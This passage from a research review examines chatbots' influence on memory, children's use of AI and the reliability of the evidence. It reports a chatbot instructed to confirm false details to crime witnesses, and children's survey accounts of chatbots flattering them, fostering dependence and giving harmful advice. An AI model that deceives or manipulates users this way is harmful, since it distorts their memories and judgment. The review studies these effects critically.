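Chan and colleagues, including Loftus, tested whether a chatbot would strengthen this effect. They showed 200 adults a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery, then had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction. One group answered no questions at this point. The other three groups answered the same 25 questions, five of which were worded as if a false detail were true. One of these groups answered in a written survey, one with a scripted chatbot that only asked the questions, and one with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that also commented on each answer.

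After another distraction, and again a week later, all participants answered questions about what they had seen. The table gives the average share of the five false details that participants reported as true.

| | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot based on a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

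The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, but it comes from the average number of false details each person accepted, which was 1.82 out of five. A few very suggestible people could produce the same average as many people who each accepted one or two.

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the written survey, so there is no clear sign that the chat format made the questions more misleading. The language model's replies seem to have misled participants more than the format did. The researchers had instructed the model to confirm the false details. When a participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left their car, it replied that the answer was correct and explained how useful the footage could be. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported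 having seen a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories from this chatbot stayed the same for a week. But the group that had answered no earlier questions reported more false details by then, perhaps because the first memory test had itself mentioned them. The chatbot's effect beyond that group therefore fell from

36.4 − 10.8 = 25.6 percentage points

to 36.8 − 20.4 = 16.4 points, a drop of about a third. The remaining effect is still large for one short conversation. The chatbot's users were also more confident in their false memories than the group without earlier questions, even after a week.

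Some of these answers may reflect deference or reasoning instead of memory. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, which claimed to have evidence. A person who does not remember a car may still say there was one because the police presumably know. The experiment also had no human interviewer making the same comments. Chan and colleagues cite a separate study in which a social robot that gave people false information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did. A person with the same script might therefore mislead witnesses just as badly.

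### False details in a discussion

The same group's follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), used less obvious misinformation. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article, then randomly assigned them to five groups. One group did nothing further. The other four either read a summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and the summary or chatbot was either accurate or included some false points.

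Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and that each condition had 36 people. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, ten genuine and five false, had appeared in the original article.

People who talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognised the fewest genuine ones. Those who talked with the honest chatbot did not show this pattern, so discussing an article with a chatbot does not by itself seem to distort memory of it. It is less clear whether the misleading summary increased false memories. The abstract says it did, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance.

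The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they remembered, whereas the police chatbot had made them more confident in its false details. This may be because the police chatbot kept telling people that their answers matched the evidence. The follow-up tested memory only once, straight after the conversation, so it does not show whether these errors last.

In both experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to mislead people. A chatbot can also introduce a false detail by mistake, such as when it summarises a story wrongly, but it would not normally do so on five chosen points. The results show how much a chatbot can distort memory when someone designs it to, and they probably overstate the effect of occasional errors.

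### From adult witnesses to children

Both experiments involved adults, so their figures should not be applied to children. Children might accept more false details, since some repeat a robot's answer even when it is plainly wrong. Children do distrust a machine after it misnames familiar objects, but that protects them only against errors they notice, and a question worded as if a false detail were true draws attention away from the error.

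A suitable test for children could use a story instead of a crime. An agent would read a picture book aloud and later ask what the bear did with its red hat, although the bear never had one. Other children would hear the same question from an adult, and a third group would hear a question without the false detail. A week later, someone who had not been present would ask each child to retell the story before asking about the hat. Mentioning the hat unprompted would be better evidence of a false memory than answering "yes" to a direct question, which some children might do just to be agreeable.

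## What is known about everyday use at home?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agent, the task and how long each child spent on it. At home, children largely make these choices themselves, and there is no randomly assigned comparison group without an agent. Most of the evidence on everyday use therefore comes from surveys, which can estimate how many children use agents but provide much less evidence about the effects.

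### How many children use chatbots

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 81% of children had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults.

Accounts of the survey differ on which children the 81% describes. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to ages 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) applies it to all the internet users surveyed, aged 8 to 17. Younger children use chatbots less, so if the 81% includes eight-year-olds, the share among teenagers is probably higher.

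Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published a similar survey in August. For *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March. They distinguished AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies market as practical tools, from AI companions such as Character.AI, which companies market as friends, partners or emotional support.

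| | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| **UK** | | |
| Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% | Children aged 11–17 or 8–17 (accounts differ) |
| Use one daily | 35% | Children who use chatbots |
| Used one for schoolwork | 53% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 |
| Used one for company or someone to talk to | 9% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 |
| **Australia** | | |
| Ever used an assistant | 78% | All children aged 10–17 |
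| Ever used a companion | 8% | All children aged 10–17 |
| Use either at least daily | 20% | Children who had ever used either |

Most of these percentages describe users, so they are higher than the share of all children. If the 81% applies to the whole British age range, the share of children online who use a chatbot for company is

0.81 × 0.09 ≈ 0.07,

or about one in 14. By the same method, about 28% use a chatbot every day. The Australian figure for daily use is 16% of all children. British children may be keener users, but Ofcom also did its survey half a year later, and its users had all used a chatbot recently, whereas the Australian ones included children who had since stopped.

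Estimates of companion use depend heavily on the definition. Scientific American cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, nine times the Australian figure. Herbert and colleagues classified each product by how its maker marketed it, so their count of companion users excludes children who treat ChatGPT as a friend. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant, or about 39% of all the children surveyed, had used one for something personal or social, such as health advice or a chat about their interests.

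The Australian sample also came from an online research panel, and the researchers recruited the children through their parents. They matched the sample to the population on age, region and other characteristics, but families who join such panels may still differ from those who don't. Some children may also not have reported using companions. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

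### Advice and pressure

A third of the Australian users had asked an assistant or companion what to do in a situation, a third had asked about their physical health, and one in five had asked about their mental health or wellbeing. These figures are the survey's closest measure of influence on decisions, but they only count requests for advice. A child who asks a chatbot whether to confront a friend may ignore the answer or also ask a parent.

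A Bengali report on the British survey by the news site bdnews24.com (2026) has a headline that translates roughly as "Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions, survey says". The headline is based on the finding that just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to act like a person and make decisions. This is poor evidence that a third of teenagers let chatbots decide things for them, because the finding could include a teenager who has a chatbot play a detective and choose the next suspect.

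Some children reported pressure from the chatbot itself. Herbert and colleagues found that 13% of users had experienced at least one kind of controlling behaviour. The most common, at 8%, was that the chatbot tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. It had suggested to 5% that it was the only one who really understood them, and to 4% that they wouldn't be okay without it. Separately, 6% said it had given harmful advice, meaning it had told them it was okay to do something that might hurt them, or hurt or upset someone else.

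The researchers relied on children's memories and did not see the conversations. One child might count a routine "Would you like to know more?" as an attempt to keep them talking, while another might not notice flattery intended to do the same. The figures also count every child who had such an experience at least once, so they do not show how often it happened or whether the child went along with it.

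Chatbots can also influence children less obviously, by agreeing with them. Among the Australian users, 62% said that a chatbot had at least sometimes made them feel reassured or proved right. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. Reassurance is harmless if the child is right, but a child who asks about a quarrel gives the chatbot only one side of it, so easy reassurance could make the quarrel worse.

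Children usually started personal conversations after some practice with the chatbot. Of those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, 9% did so the first time they used it, 34% after a few times and 35% after many. Herbert and colleagues suggest that practical use becomes more personal as children grow familiar with the tool and perhaps trust it more. This is plausible, but a child who opens ChatGPT every day for homework may also turn to it with a personal problem because it is at hand. If the pattern is common, parents who approve a chatbot for homework can't assume that their child will use it only for homework.

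### Children with AI toys

Surveys of chatbots provide little information about younger children, who may first encounter a language model inside a soft toy. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Washington watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play on campus with three plush toys from the company Curio (UW News, *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy*, 2026). The toys talk, remember earlier conversations and adapt their replies to the child. The children came for two sessions and afterwards filled in comic panels to show what might happen if they kept playing.

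At first, the children were curious. They asked the toys their names and tickled the toys' toes to see if they would react, and were disappointed when they did not. Some replies delighted the children, such as when a toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys often failed to answer harder questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

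This study describes eight children, so we can't infer from it how common such reactions are. The children also played in a group, where insulting a toy makes the others laugh. A child alone might be kinder to it or switch it off. The researchers didn't compare the toy with an ordinary doll, and children are sometimes rough with those too.

Still, the observation is evidence against assuming that children will bond with any toy that talks. Co-lead author Aayushi Dangol warns that such toys may give wrong answers, flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment. In these sessions, poor speech recognition seems to have hindered attachment. Better recognition would remove much of the frustration, so attachment may become more likely. Two sessions also could not show how long children keep playing with such a toy, which co-author Jason Yip says nobody yet knows.

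### Which came first?

In many surveys, young people who rely on chatbots for company or support are lonelier or more anxious than others. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion chatbot, compared with 7% of children without a disability. In an experiment described earlier, adolescents who preferred the chatbot that spoke like a friend were also more anxious.

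It is tempting to read such results as evidence of harm, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots harmed nobody. Take an invented group of 1,000 children, of whom 200 are lonely. Suppose that 30% of the lonely children try a companion, because they want someone to talk to, and that 10% of the others try one out of curiosity. That makes 60 lonely users and 80 others, so the share of users who are lonely is

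60 ÷ (60 + 80) ≈ 43%.

Of the 860 children who never tried a companion, 140 (16%) are lonely. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although in this example the companion had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

A third factor can also lead to both anxiety and dependence on AI. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports a survey in which adolescents who had experienced emotional abuse were more anxious and depended more on AI. Abuse at home could cause the anxiety and give the child a reason to look for comfort elsewhere. A survey done at one time can't distinguish this from a chatbot making children anxious. Researchers sometimes fit a model in which one factor works through another, but as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out, such a model does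 not establish which factor came first.

### Following the same people over time

A better approach is to question the same children at least twice. Researchers can then check whether children who were more anxious at the start became more dependent on AI, and vice versa, after adjusting for their initial levels of both.

Nagata and colleagues' review of research on adolescents describes evidence of this kind as "especially limited". It cites one study, of Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. Wanting to escape from feelings or to connect socially explained part of this link. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. The result supports the view that struggling children seek out chatbots, which could explain some of what surveys find. It does not rule out harm, because a study can miss a small effect, and a few children can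 get much worse without noticeably changing the average.

Findings for older people are more mixed. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a year-long study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn with 2,149 participants in four English-speaking countries, 979 of whom completed all four surveys. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

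In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being at the end, but the two were linked indirectly. Intensive users tended to remain so, and those who used chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

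Only the first step in that chain links an earlier measurement to a later one. Chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the end of the study were all measured in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot, rather than the other way round. The indirect link was also very small. Initial use that was one standard deviation (SD) higher was associated with well-being about 0.03 SD lower by this route. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take part in the second survey.

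*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that students who felt more supported by AI later had more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. But among students with the same level of anxiety, those who felt more supported were later slightly less lonely. The researchers do not claim that AI support caused either change. The students were also older than most of the children discussed here.

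People who choose to use a companion chatbot may differ from those who don't, and only random assignment deals properly with this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion, or played word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did this daily, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

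This result counts against a large, rapid effect on the average person. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD, and people told to use a companion may care less about it than those who sought one out. The trial also doesn't show what happens to a child who talks to the same character for a year. Researchers could study that more fairly by recruiting families who already want an AI toy, then giving half of them the toy immediately and the other half six months later. Before the second group receives the toy, researchers could compare how much time the children in each group spend with friends and whose suggestions they follow.

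### Encouragement to take risks

Nagata and colleagues cite several studies that documented chatbots encouraging risky, antisocial or otherwise harmful behaviour, including in conversations with adolescents.

A complete record of such a conversation can prove that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that the teenager would not have done it otherwise. A handful of cases also cannot show how often such conversations happen.

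Some experimental evidence suggests that encouragement of this kind can affect behaviour. In research that the same review cites, adolescents took more risks after an on-screen character encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them.

### Rules and products for minors

Existing rules deal mainly with harmful content, such as pornography, and much less with influence. Australia introduced codes for AI services on 9 March 2026 to protect children from sexual material, extreme violence, and content that promotes self-harm or disordered eating. These categories don't include a chatbot telling a child that it would be jealous of their friends. Herbert and colleagues finished their survey five days before the codes took effect, so their figures can't show whether the codes work. Repeating the survey would allow a before-and-after comparison, although the chatbots will also have changed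 by then.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A companion app could easily meet all three conditions. The government has since consulted on further measures, including possible age restrictions on AI chatbots, according to the *Summary of evidence document* (2026) from DSIT, the technology department. Before the consultation opened, Diciu reported for the broadcaster LBC that it would also look at the "emotionally dependent relationships" that young people may form with chatbots.

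OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens addresses influence more directly. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media describe it as a mode that starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers. Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings. When teenagers try to get a quick answer to homework, a reminder is meant to steer them towards working through the problem. Parents with linked accounts receive alerts about conversations involving self-harm or disordered eating.

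Torney and Radesky support a separate experience for teenagers but see a tension in its design. Users can make the chatbot's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, and a warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings. They had not tested the new mode when they wrote, but their organisation had found gaps in the parental controls that OpenAI introduced the year before, and had rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for mental health support. They also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or give a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, and how quickly alerts reach parents.

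No published test appears to show that any of these safeguards reduces a chatbot's influence on children. It makes sense to test them before relying on them, because a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to stop a chatbot from steering adult book buyers. A company could test one safeguard, such as the rule against encouraging dependence, by switching it on for a random half of its teenage users. Outside researchers could then compare how long the two groups talk to the chatbot, how often they ask it about personal decisions, and how much time they spend with friends.

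## How reliable are the findings?

Random assignment makes two groups comparable on average, but a randomised trial can still be wrong. A small trial can miss a real effect, and one that finds an effect may have used a test that favours the agent or a sample of children who are unlike most others. Journals also tend to favour striking results over disappointing ones, so the average published effect can be too large even if all researchers report their results honestly.

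### How small an effect can a trial detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the customary threshold of 0.05. With n children in each of two groups, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about

2.8 × √(2/n) SD.

The square root gives the standard error of the difference between the groups. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80% of trials to find a significant result, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total.

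The trial of *Elinor Wonders Why* had about 80 children per group, so the smallest detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2/80) ≈ 0.44 SD.

By this calculation, the trial was too small to detect even its larger effect reliably, the 0.32 SD advantage of the responsive version over the ordinary broadcast. But the researchers had also measured the children's science knowledge beforehand. Those scores correlated at 0.76 with the final test, so they account for about 58% of the variation in it (0.76²). Adjusting for them leaves less random variation to obscure an effect:

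0.44 × √(1 − 0.76²) ≈ 0.29 SD.

The trial could therefore reliably detect an effect of 0.32 SD, but not the 0.16 SD advantage of responsive feedback over stock replies. Also adjusting for age and language skills made the estimates more precise. Xu and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.08 SD, which lower the smallest reliably detectable effect to about 0.23 SD, still above 0.16 SD.

If responsive feedback adds 0.16 SD, a trial like this one would detect it only about half the time. Significant results from such trials also tend to overstate the effect. In this trial, an estimate had to reach about 0.16 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, any significant result in favour of feedback would overstate it by more than half.

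Many studies of children have much less power than this. The talking-doll experiment had 12 children in its doll group. With 12 children in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.1 standard deviations, several times the gain in either of the large school trials.

### Four excluded children

The advantage of responsive feedback over stock replies was significant only when the researchers excluded four children with very low scores (p = 0.046, against 0.06 with them included), and the evidence is about equally weak in both analyses.

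The paper gives two different rules for excluding these children. According to the main text, they scored more than two standard deviations below the mean. According to a note to the results, they scored below their own group's lower quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. Two of the four had watched the responsive version and two the version with stock replies. The two-standard-deviation rule would also have excluded a child in the broadcast group who scored only 3 out of 45, but that child was kept, so the researchers probably used the other rule.

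Removing low scorers only from the groups that heard questions makes the questions look slightly more effective than they were. This bias matters little when comparing the responsive version with the broadcast, because the difference between them is about four times its standard error. Dropout is not a serious concern either. After starting the sessions, seven children left the responsive group, nine left the stock-reply group and five left the broadcast group, mainly because they were ill or the school closed for the summer.

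### Tests written by the researchers

Tests that researchers write for their own study tend to show larger effects than standard tests, because they cover exactly what the programme taught. Xu and colleagues wrote their own questions about the two *Elinor* episodes. These differed from the questions Elinor asked but covered the same ideas, and only some of the children had heard her explain those ideas again after they answered her questions.

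The choice of test can change a study's conclusion. In the four-week trial of robots and mathematical storybooks, reading with a robot alone improved the mathematical language that the books taught but not general numeracy, so the researchers would have reported a success if they had tested only the language.

A standard test can be too broad to detect what children learn from a short intervention. Two 11-minute cartoon episodes could hardly change a child's score on a general science test, so a test about streamlined cars and snakeskin was a reasonable choice. But the resulting effect of 0.32 SD is not directly comparable with the 0.06 SD from Tennessee, where Khanmigo users took the district's regular maths test. A small gain on a broad test may require more learning than a larger gain on a narrow one.

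The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* calls the choice of outcome measures a key weakness of the field. Some studies do not measure learning at all. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found experiments in which the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. They compare this to an open-book exam, which usually raises scores without showing that anyone has learned more.

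### Novelty, supervision and unusual samples

A talking character can hold a child's attention simply because it is new, so results from a single session may overstate the effect of using it for months. Children who tried Curio's AI toys were curious at first but soon called them ugly and evil.

Evidence from longer programmes suggests that novelty does not fully explain the gains in learning. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, updated every two months, that averages the results of studies on generative AI and mathematics. In the November version, the average effect was 0.39 SD for programmes with one hour of use and rose by 0.14 SD with each doubling of the time, which implies about 0.81 SD for eight hours. If novelty produced most of the benefit, the effect should have shrunk with longer use. However, programme length was not randomly assigned,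 and the longer programmes may also have had better teaching.

A researcher's presence can also affect children. In the *Elinor* trial, an experimenter sat in a corner, out of sight of children facing the screen, and stepped in only when a child left the seat, which six did. The same rules applied in every group, so this is unlikely to explain the differences between them. But it may have kept some children watching who would have wandered off at home.

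Some samples also differ from the children whom designers most want to help. Many children in the first storybook trial had unusually large vocabularies, and in the Beijing trial, children with stronger language skills gained more. If that is true generally, the first trial's estimate of 0.51 SD is too high for an average child.

When researchers assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, a standard correction for the similarity of classmates divides the sample by

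1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of pupils per class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone had 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, or about 37 per class. If ρ were 0.15, the correction would be about 6.4, and the trial would be as informative as one with roughly 280 unrelated pupils. An analysis that ignored the classes would make the result look far more certain than it was.

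### Do results from scripted agents apply to current chatbots?

Much of the best evidence on young children comes from studies of scripted agents. Vollmer and colleagues published their experiment with three robots in 2018, and Xu and colleagues collected the data for their storybook trial in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

The learning results probably carry over to current chatbots, because the benefit came from asking about important points and explaining the answers, and they can do both. Elinor sorted children's answers almost as well as a person did, so better language processing would have corrected few misclassified answers. Across a broader set of studies, Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.42 SD for 2022 technology and 0.74 SD for 2025 technology, but they consider the evidence for a link between effect size and the age of the technology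 inconclusive.

Xu and colleagues point out that even when Elinor sorted a child's answer correctly, its categories could be too broad to capture what the child had misunderstood. A language model could respond to the child's own words and correct a mistake that the script's writers had not expected. But it could also give a false explanation, whereas advisers to PBS KIDS had checked Elinor's questions and feedback in advance. The researchers thought it was too early to use generative AI widely in children's media without more research on its safety and educational value.

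The older experiments are a poorer guide to how chatbots influence children. The three robots picked a line without giving reasons, whereas a chatbot can defend a wrong answer at length, and chatbots persuade adults largely by supplying a lot of information. Children who have used a chatbot that is usually right may also believe it more readily than children who had never met a robot believed the robots. But more experience with AI could equally make them better at noticing its mistakes. Researchers could retest the learning results simply by keeping the story and questions from the *Elinor* episodes and randomly assigning children to prepared replies or replies from a language model.

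### What do meta-analyses find?

Several meta-analyses report very large benefits. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an effect of 0.87 SD on learning performance. Deng and colleagues reported 0.70 SD from 62 studies. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* combined 12 meta-analyses and found 0.74 SD. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, examined several types of AI and reported a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes. If the groups are equal in size, this correlation corresponds to about 1.25 SD, which would put the average student who used AI ahead of 89% of the comparison group.

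These figures are much larger than the results of the large school trials. One comes from Wang and Fan's paper, which the journal retracted on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". An earlier critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, had reported numerous errors in the data they extracted from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues found that the 51 papers Wang and Fan analysed included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study without a comparison between an experimental group and a control group, and another meta-analysis. By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post shared by NEPC, an American education policy centre.

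The underlying experiments are often weak as well. Lawson and colleagues checked 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis. The ChatGPT and control groups clearly received the same kind of teaching, apart from the chatbot, in only 11 of them. In 19, the teaching differed. For example, one group might solve problems with ChatGPT while the other had no help, so any kind of help might have produced the same gain. The other 33 papers gave too little information to tell whether the teaching was the same. In 20 of the 63 comparisons, the original researchers did not even roughly describe what the control group did. *ChatGPT in Education* examined some of the same experiments and found that only a small minority described both groups properly and used a valid measure of learning.

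Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than others, can also inflate the effects reported by small studies. The experiments reviewed by Wang and Fan and by Deng and colleagues often had small samples, according to the post shared by NEPC. With 35 students in each group, for example, and no adjustment for earlier scores, an effect has to be about 0.47 SD to be statistically significant. If researchers or journals discard results below that threshold, the remaining small studies will show large effects even if the true effect is small.

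Statisticians test for publication bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, or whether suspiciously many results are only just statistically significant. They then estimate what the average effect would have been if every study had been published. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues did this for 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. They also reanalysed the data from Wang and Fan's paper six days after it appeared.

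| Evidence | Average effect (SD) | After correction (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and learning, Wang and Fan's data | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Generative AI in science, technology, engineering and maths | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| All kinds of AI, 67 meta-analyses | About 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Generative AI in maths | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The second row shows how much the method can change the result. The preprint of *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education* reports an effect of 0.74 SD from 33 studies and says it withstood one check for missing studies. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, the published paper reports 0.076 SD after correcting for publication bias.

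Mathematics seems to be an exception, since the correction barely changed the average effect. Strohmaier and colleagues think their narrower subject and stricter rules for including studies may explain this. In November they removed one study that used another team's data without saying so and another whose control group they had misclassified. Even so, the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.72 SD. Of their 37 studies, 17 did not assign anyone at random, and only three tested pupils after a delay. In the 12 studies that randomly assigned individual pupils, the average effect was 0.35 SD.

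The effects also differ widely between studies. In mathematics, the average effect is 0.52 SD, and the effects of individual studies have a standard deviation of about 0.42 SD around it. If they follow a bell curve, about one study in nine has a true effect below zero. Some of the variation may depend on whether AI supplements or replaces the teacher. The average was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 SD when it replaced the teacher, but only four studies tested replacement.

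Across all kinds of AI, results vary so widely that Bartoš and colleagues would expect the effect in a new study to lie anywhere between −1.5 and 1.9 SD. They found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. With so much variation, a school choosing an AI tutor can learn little from the overall average of 0.20 SD. A trial of the specific product with similar pupils would be more useful.

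Generative AI has a similarly small effect in the narrower case of learning to program. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), the estimate stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD no matter which single study the researchers left out, and they found no sign of publication bias.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A replication repeats an experiment with new participants to see whether the result holds, and sometimes it does not. Heyselaar repeated Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment on a much larger scale and did not find the original effect.

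The findings on political persuasion are the best replicated. Separate experiments in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland all found that chatbots shifted adults' opinions, though by different amounts. The evidence on storybooks is also encouraging, because the Beijing trial used the same four-group design as the American one and also found that an agent's questions improved comprehension. The same researchers ran both the original study that found false memories after a conversation with a chatbot and its follow-up, so no independent team has yet confirmed that result.

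Most findings about children's behaviour come from one experiment each. There is no known replication of the line task with children and robots, or of the experiment in which an agent taught children to say "bungo". Xu and colleagues call for a replication of the *Elinor* trial with children from a wider range of backgrounds, because almost all the children in it were Hispanic and attended one school. They also promised to make their data, analysis code and materials public, which would make an exact repeat fairly easy. Experiments with chatbots based on language models are harder to repeat, because the company may change or withdraw the model before another team tries.

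### Who paid for the research?

Companies have tested some of the most prominent products themselves. Google helped run both the Sierra Leonean trial of Gemini and the British trial of a supervised AI tutor. The education researcher Ben Williamson notes in the post shared by NEPC that OpenAI has also developed tools to measure what students learn from ChatGPT's Study Mode. He warns that technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence because so much academic research is poor.

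A company testing its own product has a financial reason to choose favourable conditions, an easy comparison or the most flattering figure. Google's gain of 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone was larger than the 0.06 SD that independently funded researchers found for Khanmigo, but the countries, lessons and tests also differed, so funding may not explain the difference. Google registered its trial in advance and used outside testers, which limited its influence on the result, but these steps would not reveal whether a company had run other trials and not published them.

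Organisations sometimes publish unfavourable findings about their own products. For example, University of Maryland researchers linked a study assistant built by the university to lower grades. The US National Science Foundation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting funded the *Elinor* research with public money. PBS KIDS, a partner in the project, planned to distribute the interactive episodes and so had an interest in their success, though the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

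### Grading the main claims

The grades in the table show how strong the evidence is for each claim, not how large the effect is. "Strong" means that more than one team found the effect and at least one trial was large enough to detect it reliably. "Moderate" means one large trial, or several trials that broadly agree but leave an important doubt. "Weak" means a single small study, conflicting results or an estimate too imprecise to support the claim. Each grade applies only to the ages and delays shown.

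| Claim | Trials | Ages | Size of effect | When tested | Replication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young children trust a machine less after it misnames familiar objects | 2 | 3–6 | No figure in SD | Same session | Two teams agree | Moderate |
| Robots that agree on a wrong answer lead some children to repeat it | 1 | 7–9 | Accuracy 12 points lower | Same session | No known repeat with children | Weak |
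| Children use a habit learned from an agent with their parents | 1, no control group | 5–10 | 13 of 19 children | Same session, then at home | No known repeat | Weak |
| Agents change what children want or buy | None | – | – | – | – | Untested |
| A chatbot can steer shoppers to sponsored products | 1 | Adults | 61% chose one, against 27% with neutral descriptions | Same session | No known repeat | Moderate |
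| Chatbots shift political opinions | Several | Adults | About 2–13 points out of 100 | Straight after; in one study, a seventh remained after 5–10 months | Yes, in four countries | Strong |
| An agent's questions and replies improve understanding of a story or programme | 3 | 3–7 | About 0.3–0.5 SD | Straight after | Yes, in the US and China | Strong |
| Responsive feedback adds to the benefit of questions | 1 with an AI character | 4–7 | 0.16 SD | Straight after | Related studies conflict | Weak |
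| An agent is as good as an adult at discussing a story | 2 | 3–6 | No clear difference, but an adult advantage of 0.44 SD is possible | Straight after | Similar result in China | Weak |
| AI tutors raise maths scores at school | 2 large trials | About 11 and over | 0.06 and 0.26 SD | During or at the end of the programme | Same direction, different sizes | Moderate |
| Practising with a chatbot that gives answers lowers later scores without help | 1 in schools | Secondary pupils | −0.19 SD | End of the session | Related trials with adults conflict | Moderate |
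| A chatbot instructed to mislead can create false memories | 2 | Adults | 26 points more false details straight after, 16 points a week later | Up to a week | Same team only | Moderate |
| Companion chatbots make people lonelier | 1 | Adults | No overall effect | Three weeks | Surveys conflict | Weak |
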